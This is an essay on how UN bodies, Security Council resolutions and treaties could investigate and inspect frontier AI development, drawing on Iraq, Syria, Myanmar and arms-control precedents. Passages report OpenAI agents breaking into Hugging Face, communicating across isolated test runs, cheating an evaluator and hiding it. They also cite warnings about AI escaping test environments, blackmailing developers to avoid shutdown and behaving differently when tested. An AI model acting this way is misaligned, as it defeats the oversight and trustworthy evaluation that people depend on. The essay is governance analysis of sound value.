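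The automatic version is clearly better for states in the second row, which might include the United Arab Emirates with its American data centres. The United States could not veto inspections there because it would have accepted the rule years earlier. Drafters could extend the resolution to states outside the treaty by choosing a different trigger, such as an agency report of a large undeclared data centre, but more governments would then object that the Council was imposing a treaty they had rejected.

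Goldschmidt's proposal applied only to states without recognized nuclear weapons, so it exempted all five permanent members. An AI resolution with a similar exemption would be more likely to pass, but it would not cover the American and Chinese laboratories.

Supplier countries could carry out one part of the scheme without the Council. Goldschmidt suggested that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, sell equipment only to facilities whose safeguards would continue after withdrawal from the treaty. Governments that control the supply of advanced AI chips could likewise require buyers to accept monitoring for as long as the chips were in use. A buyer that later left the AI treaty would still have to accept monitoring under the terms of sale. Such a rule could cover most countries that import their chips, though not the United States, and China only to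 the extent that it still depended on foreign chips.

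## Bodies created by the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council

In December 2016, the General Assembly created a body to collect evidence about the war in Syria. That body was starting its work when Russia's vetoes in the Security Council closed the Joint Investigative Mechanism for Syria in November 2017. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so a large enough majority of governments can create such a body, fund it and publish its findings even if all five permanent members of the Security Council object. However, the majority cannot order a state to let the investigators in.

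### What the Assembly can do by majority vote

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly take up almost any subject but gives it weak powers. Article 10 lets it discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations. Article 11 applies these powers to peace and disarmament, Article 13 lets the Assembly commission studies, and Article 14 lets it recommend ways of settling situations that could harm friendly relations between nations. Article 22 lets it create subsidiary organs. The Assembly also approves the UN budget and divides the cost among the members. Budget decisions and recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and most other decisions need a simple majority.

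Two provisions protect the Security Council's role. Under Article 11, the Assembly must refer any question that requires "action" to the Council, and under Article 12, it may not make recommendations on a dispute the Council is handling. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, except on internal matters such as the budget.

In November 1950, after Soviet vetoes had blocked the Security Council over Korea, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. It allows the Assembly to meet in emergency session and recommend collective measures when a veto prevents the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace. Any nine Council members can call the session, because the vote is procedural and cannot be vetoed. The Council called one in February 2022, two days after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The 1950 resolution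 also created a Peace Observation Commission to report on dangerous tensions, which could enter a country only with that country's consent.

The International Court of Justice clarified the limits of the General Assembly's powers in its 1962 advisory opinion on *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*. The Soviet Union had refused to pay for peacekeepers in Egypt and the Congo, and France had refused to pay for those in the Congo. The Court found, by nine votes to five, that the costs were expenses of the UN, which all members had to share. It reasoned that the Security Council's responsibility for peace is primary but not exclusive, and that Article 11 of the UN Charter reserves only coercive action to the Council. The Assembly could therefore organize a peacekeeping force as long as the host state agreed.

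The force in Egypt depended on that agreement. Israel refused to host the peacekeepers, so they stayed on the Egyptian side of the line. Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967, the force left, and war broke out in June. Even after the opinion, the Soviet Union and France would not pay, and in 1965 the United States gave up trying to suspend their votes in the Assembly. AI inspectors whom the Assembly sent to a willing country could likewise lose their access suddenly. The United States, which owes 22 per cent of the regular UN budget, could also leave them seriously short of money by not paying.

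The Human Rights Council has similar limits. The Assembly created it in 2006 and elects its 47 members, who decide by simple majority. It can appoint investigators and publish what they find, but it cannot compel a government to admit the investigators.

### An investigation that any state can request

The Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons is the simplest of these arrangements to start, because no organ has to vote and so no state can veto an investigation. In November 1987 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a request that the Secretary-General investigate any member state's report of such use. The Security Council endorsed the arrangement the following year. A government writes to the Secretary-General, who decides whether the evidence justifies an investigation.

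The mechanism has no permanent body of inspectors. The UN's disarmament office keeps a roster of experts and laboratories nominated by governments, and relies heavily on donations to train them. This arrangement costs little, but the UN has to find staff and money for a mission after an attack.

Secretaries-General had sent teams of this kind before 1987. In March 1984 specialists went to Iran, which had accused Iraq of using chemical weapons, and confirmed the use of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. They did not need Iraq's permission because the victims, the soil and the unexploded bombs were in Iran.

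Access was harder to get in Syria, where the government controlled the capital and was a suspect. In March 2013 Syria asked for an investigation of an attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. France and the United Kingdom reported other attacks, but Syria refused to let the investigators look into them. The dispute kept the team out of Damascus until 18 August. The sarin attack on the suburb of Ghouta, which led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, took place three days later. The Secretary-General sent his disarmament chief to negotiate access, and the team came under sniper fire on its way into the area on 26 August. It collected rocket fragments, soil and blood samples, and 85 per cent of the blood samples tested positive for sarin. The report, published on 16 September, found "clear and convincing evidence" of a sarin attack but did not name the attacker,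 because the team had no mandate to do so.

An AI version could work well for governments that an AI system had harmed. Australia, for instance, could invite a UN team to examine how an OpenAI agent got into its health statistics database. The team could study the Australian server logs without the US government's permission. It would need records held in the United States to find out why the agent had done it and whether OpenAI's staff had noticed, and getting those records would require the cooperation of the company or the US government.

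### The Syria evidence mechanism

Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court in May 2014. On 21 December 2016 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 71/248, drafted by Liechtenstein, by 105 votes to 15 with 52 abstentions. It created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) to collect and preserve evidence of the most serious crimes in Syria since 2011 and to prepare files for courts that could try them. The IIIM cannot charge anyone, issue warrants or compel a witness to speak.

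Russia told the Secretary-General in February 2017 that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. It argued that the Assembly has no prosecutorial functions and so could not give any to a subsidiary organ, that Article 12 barred the resolution because the Security Council was dealing with Syria, and that Syria had not consented to the investigation.

Supporters answered each objection. The IIIM does not prosecute, and gathering information is well within the Assembly's power to study and discuss. Even if the IIIM's work were partly judicial, the Assembly could still create it, because the International Court of Justice had accepted in 1954 that the Assembly could create a tribunal without being a court itself. On Article 12, the Court observed in 2004 that the Assembly and the Security Council had increasingly dealt with the same matter in parallel, and it accepted the practice. Investigators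 would have needed Syria's consent to enter the country, but an office in Geneva did not need it to receive documents that others offered.

The last answer is the most persuasive, and it also explains why the resolution was lawful, since the Assembly had claimed no power over Syria. An AI body that only received and analysed evidence would be lawful for the same reason. If the body claimed a right to enter laboratories, states could raise Russia's objection again, and they would probably be right.

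Donations paid for the IIIM at first, and fundraising took up time that its staff needed for the evidence. Despite Russian opposition, the Assembly moved it onto the regular UN budget from 2020, at a cost of somewhat under $20 million a year. The IIIM has built a large archive of documents, videos and testimony, and has answered several hundred requests from prosecutors in more than a dozen countries, mostly in Europe. Bashar al-Assad's government never let IIIM staff into Syria. The IIIM's head, Robert Petit, first visited Damascus in December 2024, after Assad had fled. The archive was useful long before then, but for eight years the IIIM could not get some of the most direct evidence, which was in the files of Assad's prisons and intelligence services.

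### Investigating Myanmar from outside

In March 2017 the Human Rights Council decided, without a vote, to send a fact-finding mission to Myanmar, where soldiers were accused of atrocities against the Rohingya minority. Myanmar's government refused visas to the three experts and their staff. A much larger army campaign began that August and drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

The mission worked from the countries around Myanmar. Its staff interviewed 875 victims and witnesses, choosing them separately and checking their accounts against one another. They also compared the testimony with authenticated photographs, videos and documents, and with satellite images showing that at least 392 villages had been partly or wholly destroyed. The mission accepted a finding only if it had "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal court applies.

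In August 2018 the mission called for Myanmar's top generals, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. Facebook removed his account the same day. A second report, in 2019, mapped the army's business interests and named 14 foreign companies that had supplied it with weapons and related equipment. The Gambia relied heavily on the mission's work when it sued Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice that November.

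A fact-finding mission is temporary, so in September 2018 the Human Rights Council voted 35 to 3, with 7 abstentions, to create a longer-lasting evidence mechanism for Myanmar. China voted against it. The mechanism took over the mission's evidence and costs roughly $15 million a year. Myanmar has cooperated with neither body.

The Myanmar investigators could work without entering the country because burned villages were visible from space and hundreds of thousands of witnesses had crossed a border. A secret training run would leave much less for outsiders to see. Perhaps a few dozen people would know its purpose, and most of them would still work for the company. The mission's tracing of arms suppliers is a closer model, since investigators could trace sales of chips and cooling equipment the same way.

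### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly has already created two bodies for AI, and neither conducts investigations. Resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The Panel's forty experts review existing research, and the Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss it. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes the Panel's main product as an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel's chairs answer questions in the Assembly up to twice a year.

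The United States let the resolution pass. The same morning, it insisted on a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. By February 2026 it was openly hostile to the Panel and demanded a recorded vote on the appointment of its members. The Assembly approved the appointment by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate calling the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*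 (2026) reported that Russia, China and America's European and Asian allies all voted in favour.

The United States cast one of those two votes against, which would have been a veto in the Security Council but did not change the outcome in the Assembly. Two American scientists now sit on the Panel. However, the 117 members in favour were voting for a body that imposes no obligations on governments, and some would probably have voted differently on one with investigators. Another 72 members did not vote.

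Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank. The Panel's members serve three-year terms and, like UNMOVIC's staff, have promised not to take instructions from any government. The Panel's funding is less secure because it depends on a few donors, who could stop giving. The Panel said it could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. No leading American or Chinese developer has its headquarters in any of the donor countries, which helps the Panel's independence.

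The Panel first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report in time for the Dialogue in July. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities are improving faster than the ability to measure them, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It described the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic". The Panel also warned that leading models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and can produce misleading results, which is a concern for any inspectorate that would rely on test scores.

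More than 3,000 people from 163 national delegations and over a thousand organizations attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It ended with a chairs' summary in which the recurring themes were unequal access to AI, capacity-building and the protection of human rights and children. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres also used the meeting to announce a child safety pledge, an AI fund, a training network and an environmental transparency initiative. None of these would check what a frontier developer is doing. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

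Resolution 79/325 confines both bodies to non-military matters. The Panel therefore does not cover autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. This makes it harder for the Panel to supply evidence about biological weapons, the easiest basis for a Security Council finding on AI. The restriction was a political choice that the Assembly could reverse. The Stimson Center notes that the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI in December 2024.

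### The Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It reported that the agents had also communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The Panel drew on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. It reviewed methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but made no recommendations. It observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, which is a good argument for collecting reports internationally.

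In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that this blamed the model for its developer's failures. In their view, the agents did what their fixed goal and weak restrictions made likely, and ordinary corporate liability would be a better remedy than new technical controls. They also criticized the Panel as opaque. Their complaint about liability is only partly fair. As they acknowledge, the brief calls civil liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the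 costs and suggests how insurers could encourage caution, though it also lists difficulties in applying liability to advanced AI. Their complaint about openness has some outside support, since the United Kingdom had already asked the Panel in February to publish its working procedures. On the main dispute, both explanations can be true, because a developer can be negligent and its training methods can also produce deceptive agents.

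How much weight each deserves depends partly on what OpenAI's staff knew and when. The Panel has no right to demand internal messages or complete logs, so it had to base its account on what the companies and METR had released. The Syria and Myanmar mechanisms cannot demand evidence either, but they can seek it from witnesses and governments, whereas the Panel's job is to synthesize existing research.

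### The call for red lines

Two weeks earlier, on 7 September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, had asked the countries that host AI development or are part of its supply chains to agree on red lines, things that AI must never do. He told the Human Rights Council that an AI which escapes its test environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". He also wanted independent verification instead of companies' own reports, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.

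Türk's red lines concern what a system is able to do, whereas the European Union's existing prohibitions, such as its ban on social scoring, concern how people use AI and so would not cover a dangerous model before its release. More than 200 public figures had called in September 2025 for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them, but governments have made no such agreement.

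The Human Rights Council could not impose red lines, but it could appoint investigators to report on whether companies had crossed a line that some governments had accepted. A large power on the Council can lose such a vote, as China did when a majority created the Myanmar mechanism over its objection. The investigators would be denied access, as their colleagues were in Myanmar, but many AI companies, unlike Myanmar's generals, need customers and investors who might care about the findings.

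### Tasks that need a power of entry

On 24 November, Guterres asked the Security Council to use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", Xinhua reported. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses a day earlier in Bridgetown. An Assembly body could do much of this work without on-site inspections.

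| Task | Possible without entry | Needs entry, or the developer's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Collect reports from companies, victims and governments, and look for patterns | Check whether a company has left incidents out |
| Evaluations | Test released models and compare companies' published results | Test a model that the company uses only internally |
| Whistleblower evidence | Interview current and former staff, and compare their documents | Check copies against the original logs |
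| Computing power | Estimate capacity from satellite images, chip sales and electricity use | Count the chips and establish what they are running |
| Limits on training | Investigate rumours of a forbidden run | Confirm that no run is taking place, or watch staff delete a model |

Incident reporting is the most promising task, because many incidents have a victim outside the company that caused them. Hugging Face could describe the July break-in whether or not OpenAI wanted it to. But if an agent tries to escape and fails, only its developer may know about the near miss, and an Assembly resolution could recommend, but not require, that the developer report it. National laws could require such reports and let regulators pass them on to the UN body.

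Published evaluations have a similar limit. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. An outside body could ask for access on the terms Anthropic gave METR. If a company refused, the body could publish the refusal, which might embarrass the company but would not reveal what the model could do.

Whistleblowers could partly make up for this. Under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, national courts and police may not search the organization's archives, so an employee's documents would be safer with a UN body than with a newspaper. But the company could still sue the employee for breach of confidence, and a government could prosecute if the documents were secret. The body could conceal a source's name and take evidence from people who had moved abroad, as the Myanmar investigators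 did, but protection from dismissal or prosecution would have to come from the law of the employee's own country.

The last two rows of the table matter most for an agreement to limit AI development. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much heat it gives off, but not whether its chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. An Assembly body could check how the chips are used only if the host government invited it. Some governments might invite it to reassure their neighbours or attract investment. A government with a secret project could refuse without breaking any obligation to the Assembly.

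## How fast each kind of body can be founded

The General Assembly can found a body with a single vote, but inspectors with a right to enter data centres need a Security Council decision or a treaty. Many people assume that the Council is fast and treaties are slow. To test this, it helps to divide the founding of an inspectorate into three intervals:

- negotiation, from the crisis that makes governments act to an agreed text;
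- entry into force, from the agreed text to the day it becomes legally binding;
- deployment, from that day to the first inspection.

A Council resolution can bind states as soon as the Council adopts it, with no wait for entry into force, while a treaty has to go through all three intervals.

| Body | Starting point | Text agreed | In force | First inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | End of the fighting over Kuwait, 28 February 1991 | 3 April 1991 (five weeks) | Same day | 9 June 1991 (ten weeks) |
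| UNMOVIC | Inspectors leave Iraq, 16 December 1998 | 17 December 1999 (one year) | Same day | 27 November 2002 (almost three years) |
| IAEA | President Eisenhower proposes an atomic agency, 8 December 1953 | 23 October 1956 (almost three years) | 29 July 1957 (nine months) | 1962 (about five years) |
| OPCW | UN specialists confirm chemical attacks on Iran, March 1984 | 3 September 1992 (eight and a half years) | 29 April 1997 (over four and a half years) | June 1997 (a matter of weeks) |
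| Nuclear test-ban organization (CTBTO) | Formal talks open, January 1994 | 10 September 1996 (over two and a half years) | Not in force after thirty years | None |

The starting points are partly a matter of judgement. Counting from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait would add seven months to UNSCOM's negotiation, and counting from Hiroshima would add more than eight years to the IAEA's.

### The Council at its fastest and slowest

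UNSCOM is the best evidence for the Council's speed, although Iraq had just lost a war and was in a weak position to bargain. According to the United Nations account, the Secretary-General sent the Council a plan for the commission on 18 April and the Council accepted it the next day. IAEA inspectors began the first nuclear inspection on 15 May, the day after the letters on inspectors' rights took effect. UNSCOM began its first chemical inspection on 9 June, according to its *Chronology of Main Events*. The IAEA probably started sooner because it already had trained staff.

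UNMOVIC had none of these advantages. The Council argued for a year over its design and the future of sanctions, and the dispute over its chairman delayed it further. UNMOVIC's *Chronology of Main Events* shows that Blix took up the post on 1 March 2000 and that the first training course for inspectors ran from 11 July to 10 August, so UNMOVIC had trained inspectors within eight months of its founding. But BBC News notes that Iraq had rejected the resolution, and the inspectors waited more than two years for Iraq to reverse its decision.

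UNMOVIC's preparation helped once Iraq agreed to admit inspectors. Resolution 1441 allowed 45 days for inspections to resume, according to the United Nations, and they resumed in 19. By then UNMOVIC was on its sixth training course.

A Security Council resolution on AI data centres would probably take longer than the one that created UNSCOM. The permanent members disagree about AI, and the host country would not be under pressure from military defeat and sanctions, as Iraq was.

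### What takes the time in a treaty

Negotiators spend much of their time on access, because each government has to consider inspections of its own sites. In April 1984 the United States proposed a chemical weapons treaty with short-notice inspections that no member could refuse. The Soviet Union rejected the idea, then accepted it in August 1987. American officials now had to take seriously the prospect of Soviet inspectors at secret American facilities, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules. The negotiators compromised on managed access. Negotiators of an AI treaty could lose years in the same way if a government proposed strict inspections expecting its rival to refuse.

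Once governments have a text, they sign it, which normally shows support without binding the state to the treaty's terms. The state becomes bound when it ratifies, which usually requires its parliament's approval. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. President Clinton signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Many countries must also change their own laws before they ratify, for instance to let foreign inspectors into private companies.

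Even then, the treaty does not take effect until enough states have ratified it. Its drafters choose that threshold, and their choices have varied enormously:

- The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents needed any three states, followed by a wait of thirty days.
- The IAEA's founding treaty, called its Statute, needed 18 states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.
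- The Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65 states, followed by a wait of 180 days.
- The test-ban treaty needs all 44 states on a list, followed by a wait of 180 days.

The ratification dates in the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) show how the IAEA's threshold worked. Nineteen states had ratified by 16 July 1957, but the Soviet Union was the only one of the five named powers among them. The Statute took effect on 29 July, when Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States all deposited their ratifications. The agency could not start without most of the leading nuclear countries, but no single one of them could block it.

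The Chemical Weapons Convention's ratification threshold put pressure on hesitant governments. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, which fixed the starting date at 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. By staying out, the United States would have lost an initial seat on the Executive Council and places for Americans on the inspectorate. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April, five days before the deadline.

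### The test-ban treaty's 44 states

The test-ban treaty removes this pressure because it cannot enter into force until the hesitating states ratify it. It requires ratification by every country that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Several governments wanted this requirement because they did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test. India objected and blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, so the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

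By the end of 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 35 of the 44 had ratified it. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the other nine. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Each can justify waiting by pointing to the others. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

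The treaty's supporters have held fourteen conferences on bringing it into force, most recently in 2025. They can urge the nine to ratify but cannot waive the requirement. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America handled this problem better. Its conditions were also demanding, including ratification by every state in the region, but any state could waive them and bring the treaty into force for itself.

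An AI treaty that required both American and Chinese ratification would let either country block it from taking effect. If it required neither, the agency might have little important to inspect. The drafters could follow the IAEA's model and require ratification by, say, twenty states, including at least one of the two. They could also start the agency early, so that it could hire staff and inspect willing members, and delay any limits on training until both countries had joined.

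### Six months from Chernobyl to a treaty in force

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not disclose the accident for nearly three days. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges states to report such accidents, was in force by 27 October, six months after the explosion. The Security Council took twice as long just to agree on UNMOVIC.

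On 21 May, the IAEA's Board called for experts to draft the treaty. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on the text by consensus. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the agency's General Conference adopted the treaty on 26 September and that 50 states signed it immediately.

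The negotiators could work fast partly because they based the convention on guidelines for reporting accidents, which the IAEA had published in 1984 and the Soviet Union had helped to draft. The agency also already had a headquarters, a Board and a conference of members that could adopt the convention.

The rules on consent saved more time. Article 12 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) allows a state to bind itself by signing, without ratifying. Three states did so on the first day, and the convention took effect thirty days later.

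The convention also required little of governments. They must report an accident only if radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety, and nobody gains a right to inspect their reactors. Several countries wanted the duty to cover accidents with nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands wanted reports of any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. The conference referred these proposals to the Board for later discussion. Blix, then head of the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

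Even modest demands on states add time, as a companion treaty on emergency assistance shows. The IAEA adopted it on the same day as the notification convention and with the same three-state threshold, but it took effect on 26 February 1987, four months after the notification convention did. It gives foreign aid workers immunity from arrest, lawsuits and taxes, and many states needed new legislation before they could accept it. AI inspectors would need similar immunities and rights of entry.

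The Chernobyl case is therefore a good precedent for a treaty on reporting AI incidents, which could require many states to use something like the planned US–China incident channel. It is much weaker evidence that governments could found an inspectorate in six months.

### Ways to speed up a treaty

A state can agree to follow a treaty before it formally takes effect for that state, which is called **provisional application**. Article 13 of the notification convention allows this, and Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention this way in 2013. Provisional application can last a long time. Governments applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it.

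A state can usually stop provisional application by giving notice, and some constitutions forbid governments to take on important duties without parliament's approval. Provisional application would suit an AI treaty's duties to declare large data centres and report incidents, which many governments could carry out under existing law. Compulsory inspections of private companies would be harder to start this way.

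A **preparatory commission** is a temporary body that hires staff, writes procedures and buys equipment while states are still ratifying a treaty. The OPCW's commission began work in 1993 and trained inspectors before the convention took effect, so the first inspections followed within weeks. The IAEA also had a commission, but the agency had no inspection rules when it opened. Its Board approved the first set in 1961, and Norway received the first safeguards inspection the following year, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

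The test-ban treaty's commission has gone furthest. It was set up in November 1996 and now has 325 staff and a budget of about $139 million a year. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations that listen for explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles. Some are in China and the United States, although neither has ratified the treaty. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. The commission has no right to carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. Its staff practise instead and planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026.

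An AI commission could similarly collect satellite images, chip sales data and voluntary declarations, and rehearse inspections in willing companies' data centres, but it could not demand entry to a suspicious one.

Governments can also split an agreement into a **framework treaty**, which sets up institutions and general duties, and later protocols, which add the demanding rules. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer didn't limit the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added limits in September 1987 and took effect in January 1989. Its members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote that binds all of them, without ratifying the change. An AI treaty would benefit from a similar rule, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed to build a given model.

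A framework convention can let governments begin quickly, but it can also let them put off the hardest commitments. In the climate negotiations, governments agreed on a framework convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

### Founding times and the pace of AI

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

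These dates could easily be wrong. The forecasters published in a hurry, warned of possible modelling errors, and relied heavily on METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. Their forecasts also change a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

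Suppose governments had a finished text on 1 January 2027. At UNSCOM's pace, the first inspection would take place that March. At the IAEA's pace, the treaty would take effect in October 2027 and inspections would begin in 2032 at the earliest. At the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty would take effect in August 2031, which would be too late even if the forecasts were three years too early. These dates exclude the time needed to negotiate the text.

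Governments could do much of the work before a crisis. They could agree on technical guidelines for inspecting a data centre, as the IAEA did for accident reports two years before Chernobyl. They could adapt the letters that Iraq signed in May 1991 into a standard agreement that covers model weights, logs and interviews and can be used under either a resolution or a treaty. A preparatory commission could keep a roster of trained inspectors, like the reserve that helped UNMOVIC start inspections 19 days after Resolution 1441.

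National parliaments could pass laws now that would give international inspectors access to large data centres once a treaty or resolution required it. This would remove one of the slowest steps in ratification and give an early sign of which governments intend to let inspectors in.

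## Legitimacy and compliance

A national law can give inspectors access to a data centre, but it cannot ensure that the staff will help them. Staff cooperation depends partly on whether they think the inspectors have a right to be there. Supporters of treaties expect consent to create that belief, while supporters of a Security Council body rely on the authority that the UN Charter gives the Council over every member.

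### Three reasons to obey

A state may follow a rule because it fears punishment, because it expects to gain, or because it believes that it ought to. Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, calls the third reason legitimacy. Legitimacy in this sense depends on what governments believe, so even an unjust rule can have it. All three reasons lead to the same behaviour, so a high rate of compliance cannot show which one motivates states. The excuses governments make when they break a rule are better evidence, although they may be insincere.

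The reason for compliance matters because an overseer who relies on fear has to keep watching and threatening. Iraq in the 1990s, for example, usually gave way under threat and then went back to obstructing the inspectors. Hurd also considers coercion unsuitable for any task that needs creativity or enthusiasm from the people under orders.

Franck (1988), in *Legitimacy in the International System*, started from the puzzle that states mostly obey international rules although there is little power to enforce them. Franck called a rule's capacity to draw states towards obeying it its **compliance pull**, and gave four indicators of how strong it would be:

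- **Determinacy** is how clearly the rule tells states what to do.
- **Symbolic validation** comes from signs of authority, such as ceremony, a recognized office or a long history.
- **Coherence** means that the rule treats similar cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules.
- **Adherence** means that the rule's makers followed accepted procedures for making rules.

A ban on training runs above a fixed number of operations would prove less determinate than it looks once developers began to argue about whether to count the computing they had used to generate training data or run failed experiments.

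### The Council's authority and its limits

The Council does well on two of Franck's indicators. Every UN member has ratified the Charter that gives the Council its powers, and its meetings and numbered resolutions carry a prestige that no new agency could match. Hurd argued in *After Anarchy* (2007) that much of the Council's power rests on governments' belief in its authority. This would explain why states seek its approval for actions they could take without it, and why its opponents work so hard to show that it is acting improperly.

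In 1992 the Security Council banned flights to and from Libya to make it surrender the two Lockerbie suspects. Libya offered to send them for trial in a neutral country, and many African governments came to think that the United States and the United Kingdom were unreasonable to refuse. By 1998 the Council's resolutions were still binding, but fewer governments were willing to carry them out. That June the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban in September unless the United States and the United Kingdom accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments agreed to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, and Libya handed over the suspects the following April.

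Coherence is the Council's weak point, because its five permanent members can impose duties on other states and veto any that would burden themselves. Several governments raised this objection to Resolution 1540. Permanent members also sometimes play down the legal force of resolutions they dislike. In March 2024 the United States abstained on Resolution 2728, which demanded a ceasefire in Gaza, and then called it non-binding. Wang lists China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen among the states that affirmed its binding force. A government facing an American-backed order to open its data centres could cite the US position on Resolution 2728 to contest the order.

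An order that exempted American and Chinese laboratories would fail the test of coherence even if the Council followed every procedure. Other states might still comply if the order required little of them, as most complied when Resolution 1540 called for reports.

### Consent as a cause of compliance

The best-known case for expecting states to keep their treaties comes from Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*. They give three grounds:

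1. Following an established rule saves effort. Officials have little time to recalculate costs and benefits, and a colleague who proposes breaking a treaty has to persuade everyone else.
2. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and may revise their view of those interests along the way. Before the 1985 ozone convention, the American position needed clearance from at least eight departments and agencies, many of which would later have to live with the result.
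3. Officials generally believe that states should keep their promises.

Chayes and Chayes argue that even victors in war seem to value the loser's formal consent, and cite the Security Council's insistence that Iraq accept Resolution 687. They think states usually break treaties because of unclear wording, a lack of money or skills, or changed circumstances. They therefore prefer technical help, openness and better dispute settlement to punishment.

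Chayes and Chayes admit that their starting point is an assumption. Nobody can measure how often states obey international law in general, because there is no sensible way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

They also distinguish compliance from success. Members of the whaling convention fully complied with its quotas, but whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high. A limit on AI computing that did not account for improvements in algorithms could fail in the same way.

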